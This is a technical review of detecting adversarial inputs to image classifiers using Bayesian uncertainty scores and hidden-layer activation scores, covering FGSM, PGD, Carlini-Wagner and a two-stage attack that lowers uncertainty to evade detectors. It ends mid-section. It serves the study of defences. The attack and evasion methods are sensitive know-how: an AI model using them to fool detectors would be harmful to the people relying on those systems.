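# Detecting adversarial inputs from model uncertainty and activation patterns, and the limits of handcrafted features

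## What an adversarial input is and what a detector has to do

An adversarial input, also called an adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. A detector is a rule, or a second model, that accepts or rejects an input before anyone uses the first model's answer. Since 2017, researchers have built many detectors on two kinds of measurement: how uncertain a neural network is about its answer, and how unusual the network's internal values are. These measurements are handcrafted features, meaning that a researcher chose the formula. These detectors have often done well on the attacks their designers tried and much worse on others.

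Adversarial inputs were a problem before deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, got past spam filters by deliberately changing the body of an email. A spammer in that work might even rewrite every character. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example" around 2014, found that deep image networks fail after changes too small for a person to see. Most research since then has used images, partly because anyone can check by eye that the true label has stayed the same.

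### Inside a classifier

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. Much of the early detection work used two small datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A third dataset, ImageNet, is harder and has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

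The network turns pixels into a label through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting values are the layer's activations, and every image produces a set of them at every layer.

The last layer gives one score per class. Researchers call these scores logits and write them Z(x). The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

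$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 1 into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the classifier outputs the first class. People often read the largest softmax value as the network's confidence, but it need not match how often the network is right.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is on a labelled image. The training algorithm does this by computing the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker can use to change the image and increase the loss without changing the weights.

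### One image and its budget

The best-known adversarial image is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original photograph correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, each in the direction that raised the loss. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with high confidence, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

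The difference between the two pictures is the perturbation, and the largest perturbation an attacker may make is the perturbation budget. Stating a budget requires a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use the three common measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

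A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity. Each of an image's 3,072 values may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between fully off and fully on, about 3% of the range, and all of them may move at once. If they all move by the full amount, the L2 distance is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. Switching a single value from fully off to fully on gives an L2 distance of only 1, but that change is almost 32 times the L-infinity budget. A budget therefore needs to be stated with its norm. Some papers write this one as ε = 8 and others as 0.031, depending on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances measures human perception perfectly.

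Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs and each weight has magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by (8/255) × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by about 1.7m. Networks can therefore tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation that is no larger.

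The wrong answers also tend to have high confidence. In an MNIST test with a much larger budget, 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple detector that rejects any image with a low top softmax value would have let most of those through.

### The attacks that recur

Detection papers test on the same handful of attacks. Some are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should predict. The others succeed if the model predicts any wrong class.

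The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produced the panda image. It takes one step, of the same size for every pixel value, and is designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that works. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and usually succeeds more often. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) and found that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being photographed with a phone. An attacker using BIM can stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer or continue well past the boundary between the classes.

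Like BIM, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the budget. For L-infinity budgets, the main difference is that PGD starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

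The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few pixels as possible, though it may change each of them a great deal. On MNIST it needs to alter only about 4% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784 in tests by Wiyatno and colleagues.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. It has L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. Its confidence setting, κ, is the minimum margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit. At κ = 0, the image is only just classified as the wrong class.

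These differences matter for a detector. An image that has barely crossed into the wrong class is near the boundary, where one might expect the network to be uncertain. A high-κ image, or one produced by many iterations of BIM, is far beyond it. A score tuned on one kind of image won't necessarily respond to the other.

### Why researchers turned to detection

The more natural defence is a classifier that still labels the image "panda" despite the perturbation. Early attempts to build one went badly. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried.

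Adversarial training held up better. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD images and got 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with the 8/255 budget. A wide network of the same family reaches 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by several points.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that, as of late 2017, no defence classified adversarial inputs correctly, so researchers had turned to detecting them. That claim understates adversarial training, which did classify a good share of them correctly. Carlini and Wagner collected ten detection schemes from seven papers of the preceding year.

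A detector has to do less than a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly. It computes a score s(x), compares the score with a threshold, and either accepts the classifier's label or rejects the input. It doesn't have to work out that the gibbon is really a panda. What happens after a rejection depends on the setting. Serban and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who double-checks an algorithm's credit decisions. A rejection there takes a few minutes of the employee's time, while a moving car has fewer ways to respond to one.

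Whether a detector works also depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker may know every weight of the classifier but does not know that a detector is in place, so he tries to fool only the classifier. An informed attacker knows the detector, including its parameters, and searches for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner, who tested ten detection schemes against both kinds of attacker, call them "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge".

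Carlini and Wagner add an intermediate case, an attacker who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but has no access to the trained version. This attacker builds a copy and designs inputs to fool it. Those inputs often fool the original too, because adversarial inputs made for one network frequently fool another, a property called transferability. Carlini and Wagner regard the unaware attacker as the easiest to defend against, so a detector that fails against that attacker will also fail against better-informed ones.

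### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a detector gives 100 clean and 100 adversarial images a suspicion score, and the scores fall into three bands. The counts are invented.

| Suspicion score | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 60 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 70 | 10 |

The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. If the owner rejects only the high band, the rates are 60% and 10%. If he rejects the medium band as well, they rise to 90% and 30%. Because rejecting more inputs can raise both rates, a detection rate is only informative alongside its false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner found, for instance, that two detectors that did very well on MNIST could reach 70% detection on CIFAR-10 only by also rejecting 40% of clean images.

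The AUC (area under the curve that plots one rate against the other) summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds in a single number. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%. In the table, an adversarial image in the high band outranks 90 of the 100 clean images and ties with 10, which gives 0.95. One in the medium band outranks 70 and ties with 20, which gives 0.80. One in the low band outranks none and ties with 70, which gives 0.35. The average, weighted by the 60, 30 and 10 adversarial images in these bands, is 0.845, so the AUC is 84.5%.

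A detector with that AUC can still raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks, because the AUC does not account for how rare attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial and the owner rejects only those in the high band, the detector catches 60 attacks and rejects 9,990 clean images, which is more than 160 false alarms for every attack caught. For most practical uses, the part of the curve that matters is the far left, where the false-positive rate is 1% or less, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ a great deal there.

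### The off-manifold assumption

The usual explanation for why a score might detect a change to an image that nobody can see comes from geometry. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and nearly all points in that space look like static. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that natural inputs lie in a small region, called the data manifold, that far fewer dimensions can describe. In a set of handwritten digits, moving within one class's part of the manifold might turn an upright 7 into a slanted one, while moving to another class's part might turn it into a 1.

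Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned from this picture in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, which introduced a detector that combined a density score with an uncertainty score. Moving along the manifold can change what an image really shows. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not what the image shows, so they inferred that it must push the image off the manifold, away from anything in the training data. They stated this explicitly as an assumption, but the inference has a gap, because some movements along the manifold, such as slanting a 7, also leave the true label unchanged. If the network misclassifies some slanted 7, an attacker can reach that mistake without leaving the manifold.

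Serban and colleagues review a study in which Gilmer and colleagues used a small synthetic dataset. Whenever the classifier had even a slight error rate, most of the points it got right lay close to a point it got wrong, and Gilmer and colleagues rejected the claim that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold. Results from such a dataset may not carry over to photographs. Still, Serban and colleagues concluded in 2018 that no study had shown the off-manifold claim to be true, and they did not count the partial success of detectors as proof.

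Some other explanations of why networks fail do not need the assumption. Wiyatno and colleagues report that Ilyas and colleagues suggested networks exploit "non-robust features", patterns that are present in the dataset but that a small perturbation can disturb. On that view, an adversarial image of a panda might contain real gibbon patterns too faint for a person to notice, and its activations might look like those for an ordinary image of a gibbon.

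A detector also needs off-manifold inputs to leave a sign that its chosen score can measure. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that distance should expose an image that lands far from the training examples of the class the network assigns to it. Distance may miss an image that lands close to them, so they added uncertainty as a second score. Attackers can evidently manipulate activations too. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack in which Sabour and colleagues altered an image, within an L-infinity limit, until its values in a chosen hidden layer resembled those of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on several well-known ImageNet networks.

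A high detection rate on FGSM or JSMA images doesn't establish that adversarial inputs in general carry the sign a detector looks for, because the sign might come from how those attacks build an image. Carlini and Wagner chose their ten schemes to separate properties intrinsic to adversarial inputs from by-products of the attacks then in use. No attacker can remove an intrinsic sign and still fool the classifier within the perturbation budget, but a different attack may not produce the same by-product, and an attacker who knows about it can try to erase it.

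## Scoring an input by the model's uncertainty

If adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, no nearby training images constrain a network's answer. Networks that fit the training data equally well could then give quite different answers to the same adversarial image. An uncertainty score measures this disagreement, and a detector rejects the input when the score is too high.

### A distribution over weights

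Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights. It starts from a prior, p(ω), which states how plausible each setting ω is before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training set D to give the posterior, p(ω | D), which favours settings that fit the training data. To classify an image x, one averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

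$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem. Functions drawn from the posterior all fit the training points but take different and rather arbitrary values elsewhere. The spread of their values at an input therefore shows roughly how far that input is from the data.

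This spread is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. For example, a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however much training data one collects. A detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty so that it doesn't flag bad handwriting as an attack.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest. It draws sets of weights one after another, and their distribution approaches the true posterior the longer it runs. But it is very slow, and *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, far below the size of a normal image classifier. Variational inference takes less computation. It picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts a member of that family to be as close as possible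 to the posterior.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step to discourage overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani showed how to interpret training with dropout as variational inference, where each random pattern of switched-off units is one draw from an approximate posterior over the weights.

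Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and runs the network T times on the same image. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, used 20 passes. (The same two Oxford researchers wrote both 2018 papers, and the order of the names tells them apart.) Pass t returns a vector of softmax probabilities, p_t. The detector computes the mean of these vectors and then their spread around it:

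$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\top} p_t \;-\; \hat{p}^{\top}\hat{p}$$

U(x) is the mean squared length of the output vectors minus the squared length of their mean. It is zero when all the passes give the same output and grows as the outputs spread out. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as the trace of the outputs' covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. Feinman and colleagues' detector uses U(x) as its uncertainty score.

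Anyone whose network already has dropout layers can compute U(x) without retraining the network or collecting adversarial images. This takes T forward passes instead of one, or less computation if only the last layers use dropout.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried to improve the score by choosing which units to switch off. Their detector adjusts the sampling probabilities for each input, layer by layer, to minimize the uncertainty. They expected this to reduce uncertainty more for clean images than for adversarial ones, so that a given threshold would reject fewer clean images by mistake.

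### Entropy and mutual information

The same T passes give two other scores. The entropy of a probability vector p is

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

With natural logarithms it is zero when one class has all the probability, and 0.693 when two classes have half each. Predictive entropy is H(p̂), the entropy of the averaged prediction. It mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

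$$I(x) = H(\hat{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The subtraction removes the uncertainty within each pass and leaves the uncertainty that comes from differences between the passes' predictions. I(x) is also the amount we would expect to learn about the weights from learning the true label of x.

Take a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, in that order.

| What the passes return | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | U(x) |
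|---|---|---|---|
| All give (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Half give (1, 0), half give (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| All give (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

When every pass returns (0.5, 0.5) for cat and dog, the predictions are consistent and the picture is ambiguous. The average is also (0.5, 0.5) when half the passes give cat a probability near 1 and the rest give dog a probability near 1, but here the network's prediction changes from pass to pass. The entropy of the average prediction is the same in both cases, while mutual information and U(x) are high only in the second.

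Suppose the image for which every pass returns (0.01, 0.99) is a photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered. All three scores are as low as they would be for an ordinary photograph of a dog, so any threshold that accepts the dog photograph also accepts the altered one.

This weakness remains even when the passes differ, because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, which is low when the average is confident. If the average is (0.01, 0.99), mutual information is at most 0.056 and U(x) at most about 0.02, however much the individual passes vary. An attacker who only raises the wrong class's average probability will therefore lower every score in the table if he raises it far enough. Smith and Gal pointed out this side effect themselves.

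They also explained why U(x), which researchers had adopted without much theory, behaves so much like mutual information. Replacing log p in the formula for I(x) with p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series, gives exactly U(x). The approximation seems to hold in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation across dropout passes and found that they ranked test samples in nearly the same order, with a Kendall rank correlation between 0.85 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The samples were not adversarial, but the results suggest that choosing between variance and mutual information matters less than choosing between either of them and entropy.

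### The argument from an ideal network

The best theoretical case for the method is Gal and Smith's proof that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They treat two classes and call an answer confident if one class gets a probability above 1 − ε, for instance above 0.9. They define an adversarial example as either a small perturbation that changes one confident answer to another, or a meaningless image far from the data that gets a confident answer.

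The theorem has two conditions:

- Each network in the average gives probability 1 to the right label of every training image, and also of every transformed copy whose label the transformation leaves alone, such as a slightly shifted digit. The designer builds these invariances into the architecture.
- Mutual information exceeds H(ε), the entropy of a two-way split of ε and 1 − ε, everywhere outside a small ball around each of those images. For ε = 0.1 that is 0.325.

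The proof relies on a network's output changing continuously with its input. Around each training image or transformed copy there is therefore a ball, the one in the second condition, where the answer stays confident and doesn't change. An input inside a ball gets the label of the image at its centre. An input outside all the balls has mutual information above 0.325. Its entropy is at least as large as its mutual information, so with two classes both probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9, and the answer isn't confident. No input can be adversarial in either case.

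Without the invariances, the result would be trivial, because a model could achieve perfect robustness by rejecting everything except its training images. Gal and Smith also use the invariances to answer Gilmer and colleagues, who had found adversarial points on the manifold of a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres. A network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres perfectly, so on this view the adversarial points arose because the network lacked this invariance. But Gal and Smith concede that nobody can list every transformation that preserves the label of a photograph.

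The proof depends mostly on the second condition, which requires high uncertainty wherever a training example doesn't settle the answer. This is very nearly the property one hoped to prove. Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is not an existence proof, and that some architectures will not raise their uncertainty fast enough to qualify. The theorem therefore describes what a posterior should satisfy, and experiments are needed to show whether any real network comes near it.

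Their own experiment gave encouraging results on a version of MNIST built from three digit classes, in which they could calculate how probable each image was. Images became less probable as the attack went on, and the mutual information of a network trained with HMC correlated strongly with low probability. They then ran the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that carries some of each step's direction into the next, with a maximum perturbation of 0.2. MIM changed 97% of an ordinary network's labels, and the network remained very confident, with an average entropy of 0.03. It changed 32% of the HMC network's labels, compared with 23% for random noise of the same size, and the average entropy under MIM was 0.59. The HMC network was often wrong but rarely confident, so its uncertainty could help a detector flag attacked images.

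At each step, the attack took its gradient from one freshly sampled network, which may have made the HMC network look better than it is. Feng and colleagues argue that an attack on a randomised classifier should use the loss of the averaged prediction, which makes the attack stronger.

### Where dropout leaves gaps

Smith and Gal tested the preference for mutual information on blends of two digits. Averaging the pixels produces something like a double exposure, which resembles nothing in the training set. Blending the digits inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, produces a plausible in-between digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information peaked for the double exposures but stayed roughly level for the plausible digits, so at least on MNIST it separated strange images from ambiguous ones.

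They then drew a map using an autoencoder that compresses each image to two numbers. Each point on the map decodes to an image, and its shading shows the dropout network's mutual information for that image. The shading was sensible near the real digits. Farther away, the map had holes where the decoded image was nonsense but the network still classified it confidently, in one case as a 2.

A plausible cause of the holes is the way variational inference approximates the posterior. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. Variational inference heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has little, so the approximation tends to settle around a single peak. The dropout passes then all sample similar networks, which may agree on an answer that a network from another peak would contradict. Gal and Smith made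 the same map with HMC and found no such holes.

They also used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the map, measures the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the points that are far from any training digit and have low mutual information. This produced confidently classified nonsense 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a gradient method, though from only 15 images. To fill the holes, they trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their passes. Pooling covered some of the holes, and on photographs of cats and dogs, a pool of five networks raised the AUC under attack from 63% to 77%.

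In their larger test, which also used cats and dogs, Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layers with dropout. The detector had to distinguish adversarial images from clean images and images with random noise. At the smaller of two budgets, mutual information reached an AUC of 73% on BIM, 66% on MIM and 56% on the fast gradient method. Predictive entropy reached only 7% on BIM and 5% on MIM, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network was more confident about the adversarial images than about the others, as in the (0.01, 0.99) row of the worked example. Flagging the most confident images instead would have given an AUC of 93% on BIM, but an attacker could evade that rule by stopping the attack sooner.

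Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. They blamed the crude approximation and expected better inference to make networks harder to fool as a side effect, without assumptions about the attacks.

### What Feng and colleagues found in the code

Six years later, Yunzhen Feng, Tim Rudner, Nikolaos Tsilivis and Julia Kempe examined the published code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors.

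One problem concerned batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and spread. A network calculates these from the current batch of images during training, and should use fixed stored values afterwards. Smith and Gal's network was still in training mode. They also ran the clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so the scores could differ between the groups because of the batches rather than the images.

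Another problem affected the noisy images. Their pixel values spanned a range of about 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which erased most of each picture and made the noisy images look very similar. The network's epistemic uncertainty about them was therefore tiny, so the detector accepted them as harmless. These counted as correct decisions, which inflated the AUC.

The third error weakened the attack, which makes any defence look stronger than it is. The network returned probabilities, and the attack software applied softmax again as if they were logits. A second softmax turns (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27), which flattens the loss that the attack is meant to maximise. Feng and colleagues found this "double softmax" in all the earlier work whose code they examined. Two papers had reported 97% accuracy on MNIST for an HMC network under PGD, but the figure fell to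 about 2% after corrections for this and other faults.

With the errors fixed, the cats-and-dogs detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. Feng and colleagues then strengthened the attack by first attacking the network with dropout off, then taking 40 steps to lower its uncertainty. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector. They used a different measure for the corrected detector, so there is no corrected AUC to compare with the original 73%.

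### Four kinds of inference under attack

To test whether this result was due only to dropout or one piece of code being poor, Feng and colleagues trained new networks with four kinds of inference: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) and function-space variational inference (FSVI). PSVI fits a separate bell curve to each weight. FSVI is a newer method that works on the functions a network computes, and it gives some of the best uncertainty estimates on ordinary data. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with L-infinity budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. HMC was too slow for CIFAR-10.

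Their measure is average selective accuracy. The test set is half clean and half adversarial. The detector rejects the most uncertain 0% of the inputs, then 1%, and so on up to 99%. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over these 100 rejection rates. Suppose the classifier gets every clean image right and every adversarial image wrong. A perfect detector removes the adversarial half first, so accuracy climbs from 50% to 100% and stays there, for an average of 84.4%. A detector that removes the clean half first scores 15.6%, and random rejection scores 50% on average.

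The attacks tested were FGSM, 40-step PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+. FGSM and PGD were designed only to make the classifier wrong. PGD+ used 40 steps for that and another 40 to lower the uncertainty, always staying within the perturbation budget. Each gradient came from the average of ten sampled networks.

| Dataset | Inference | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
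| MNIST | Dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| MNIST | PSVI | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
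| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector scored 76.97% against FGSM and 22.85% against PGD. The PGD attacker didn't know about the detector and didn't try to lower the model's uncertainty. But 40 steps towards a wrong answer made the averaged prediction more confident than it was on clean images, so the detector rejected the clean images first. FGSM's single step didn't bring the uncertainty below the level of clean images, so the detector remained partly effective.

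The FGSM column also makes the detectors look slightly better than they are. The CIFAR-10 dropout network still classified 26% of the FGSM-attacked images correctly, so random rejection would have scored about 60% there, not 50%. This is also how FSVI could score above 87.5% on MNIST. Under PGD, the network classified only 4% correctly, and random rejection would have scored about 49%, more than twice the detector's score.

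These figures come from predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues chose it because they had found no benefit from epistemic uncertainty in the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment, and they didn't repeat the whole table with mutual information or U(x). This leaves a gap, though perhaps not a large one, because mutual information must also be low when entropy is low. A detector could in principle still pick up small differences within that low range.

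Uncertainty scores are also commonly used to spot inputs of the wrong kind, and they failed at this too. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers and perturbed only the house numbers, to lower the network's uncertainty about them. The dropout network's detection score fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, close to the worst possible.

### The exception, and what it says about ideal posteriors

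HMC on MNIST is an exception in Feng and colleagues' table to their statement that all methods failed under attack. It scored 63% under PGD and 60% under PGD+, well above random rejection, so its uncertainty still gave some warning even though PGD had cut its accuracy on the attacked digits to 0.57%.

That fits Gal and Smith's diagnosis that poor approximation is a large part of the problem. On both datasets where all four methods ran, HMC kept the highest score under PGD, while the other three, which take less compute, fell far below chance. But on FashionMNIST, which is still an easy dataset, HMC scored 48% under PGD and 41% under PGD+, both worse than rejecting inputs at random. Its 60% on MNIST is also far too low for a usable detector.

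These results don't contradict the theorem, because none of the networks met its conditions. HMC with a limited number of samples only approximates the posterior. Even an exact posterior for a given architecture might be confident where the theorem requires doubt, so better inference might not be enough either. The HMC network had about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open how a larger one would behave, because training it would take a supercomputer. The result is much clearer for the approximations that people can run on image classifiers, because a standard attack on the averaged prediction is enough to make them reject the wrong images.

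Feng and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the randomised network. An attacker who can't query it may do worse, but they left attacks transferred from other networks as an open question. They also excluded detectors, such as LiBRe, that attach a Bayesian component to an existing network.

### Work since 2024

The older belief persists in a table in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which lists Bayesian networks as "less sensitive" to adversarial attacks than ordinary ones. Newer attack experiments suggest otherwise. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), adversarial images reduced the accuracy of a Bayesian ResNet-18 deepfake detector by 93.53% on average across images from five generators.

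*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked the uncertainty directly, in a very small variational network trained on MNIST. Small perturbations raised the entropy of ordinary digits so much that it no longer separated them from pictures of letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters also worked but was harder. This slightly favours the method, because an attacker who wants to evade a detector needs to lower the uncertainty. However, Feng and colleagues' PGD+ lowered it without much trouble on larger networks. Raising the uncertainty instead creates many false alarms for whoever handles the rejected inputs.

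Adversarial training seems to help against attacks that raise or lower uncertainty. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that it narrows the range of entropy values an attacker can reach for one image within a given budget, without any extra defence. They support this with theory and with tests of publicly available robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used the entropy of single networks, and say that almost nobody has tested epistemic scores this way because adversarially trained Bayesian networks are hard to find. If their result holds more widely, an uncertainty score is trustworthy partly because the classifier was already harder to fool.

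*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) is the most direct successor to the re-evaluation, and cites PGD+ as evidence that Bayesian networks are not inherently robust. It puts a probability distribution on the attack as well as on the weights. If x′ is the image that arrives and x the unknown clean original, the distribution p(x′ | x, ω) describes what an attacker might have done to x. One defence infers which originals could have produced x′ and averages the network's predictions over them. The simplest version uses the training images as the candidate originals, so it has to store the whole training set and calculate how likely an attack was to turn each image into x′. No formula gives that probability for an iterative attack such as PGD.

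Their other defence trains the network on images drawn from the attack distribution. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with a single worst-case attack and a single set of weights. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against types of attack outside it. But the defender now has to describe the attacker in advance, and uncertainty was originally appealing because it didn't require this.

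*USAD* (2026), short for uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, continues the work on detection by uncertainty. It tests eight budgets, or limits on how much an attack may change the input. At the larger budgets, it reports a perfect detection score of 1.000 against both BIM and AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. At the smallest, it scores 0.748 against AutoAttack and 0.196 against BIM. The results therefore depend heavily on the attack and the budget, even though both attacks in their usual form target only the classifier and do not try to evade the detector.

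## Scoring an input by its activations

An activation score compares an input's hidden-layer activations with those of clean training images, whereas uncertainty scores use only the network's final probabilities. A 34-layer ResNet turns a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 numbers just before its last layer, which reduces them to ten logits, so two pictures can get the same confident answer but have quite different activations. Computing an activation score usually takes one or two passes through the network, while Monte Carlo dropout takes twenty or more.

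### Why later layers looked promising

Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. A photograph of a dog, shifted sideways by a few pixels, can be farther from the original than a photograph of a cat is. Feinman and colleagues drew on earlier work suggesting that a network's deeper layers "unwrap" the data manifold, so that a class curled up in pixel space lies flatter in the activations. Straight-line distance should then be a better measure of similarity. They measured it in the last hidden layer, which also has a manageable number of dimensions.

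An adversarial image looks like the original, but the network assigns it to another class. Its activations should therefore lie near those of its true class in the early layers and near those of the wrong class in the last layers. Katzir and Elovici (2018) tested this layer by layer in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*. They compressed each layer's activations to at most 100 numbers and gave every image the majority label of its five nearest clean neighbours at that layer. Clean CIFAR-10 images seldom changed label between the later layers, while C&W images kept changing through most of the network. A detector that flagged unlikely sequences of labels reached an AUC of 0.92.

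The detector also flagged some clean images. The network misclassified 30–40% of these, compared with 6.3% of clean images overall, and the AUC rose to 0.95 when Katzir and Elovici excluded misclassified clean images. A late change of label seems to be a sign that an image is hard for the network to classify, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

Their result also makes detection with distance scores harder. If an adversarial image's activations in the last layers are close to those of the wrong class, a detector using those layers has to rely on whatever distance remains between the image and that class.

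### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues measured that gap with a kernel density estimate. Write φ(x) for the last hidden layer's activations, t for the class the network predicts, and X_t for the training images of that class. The density is

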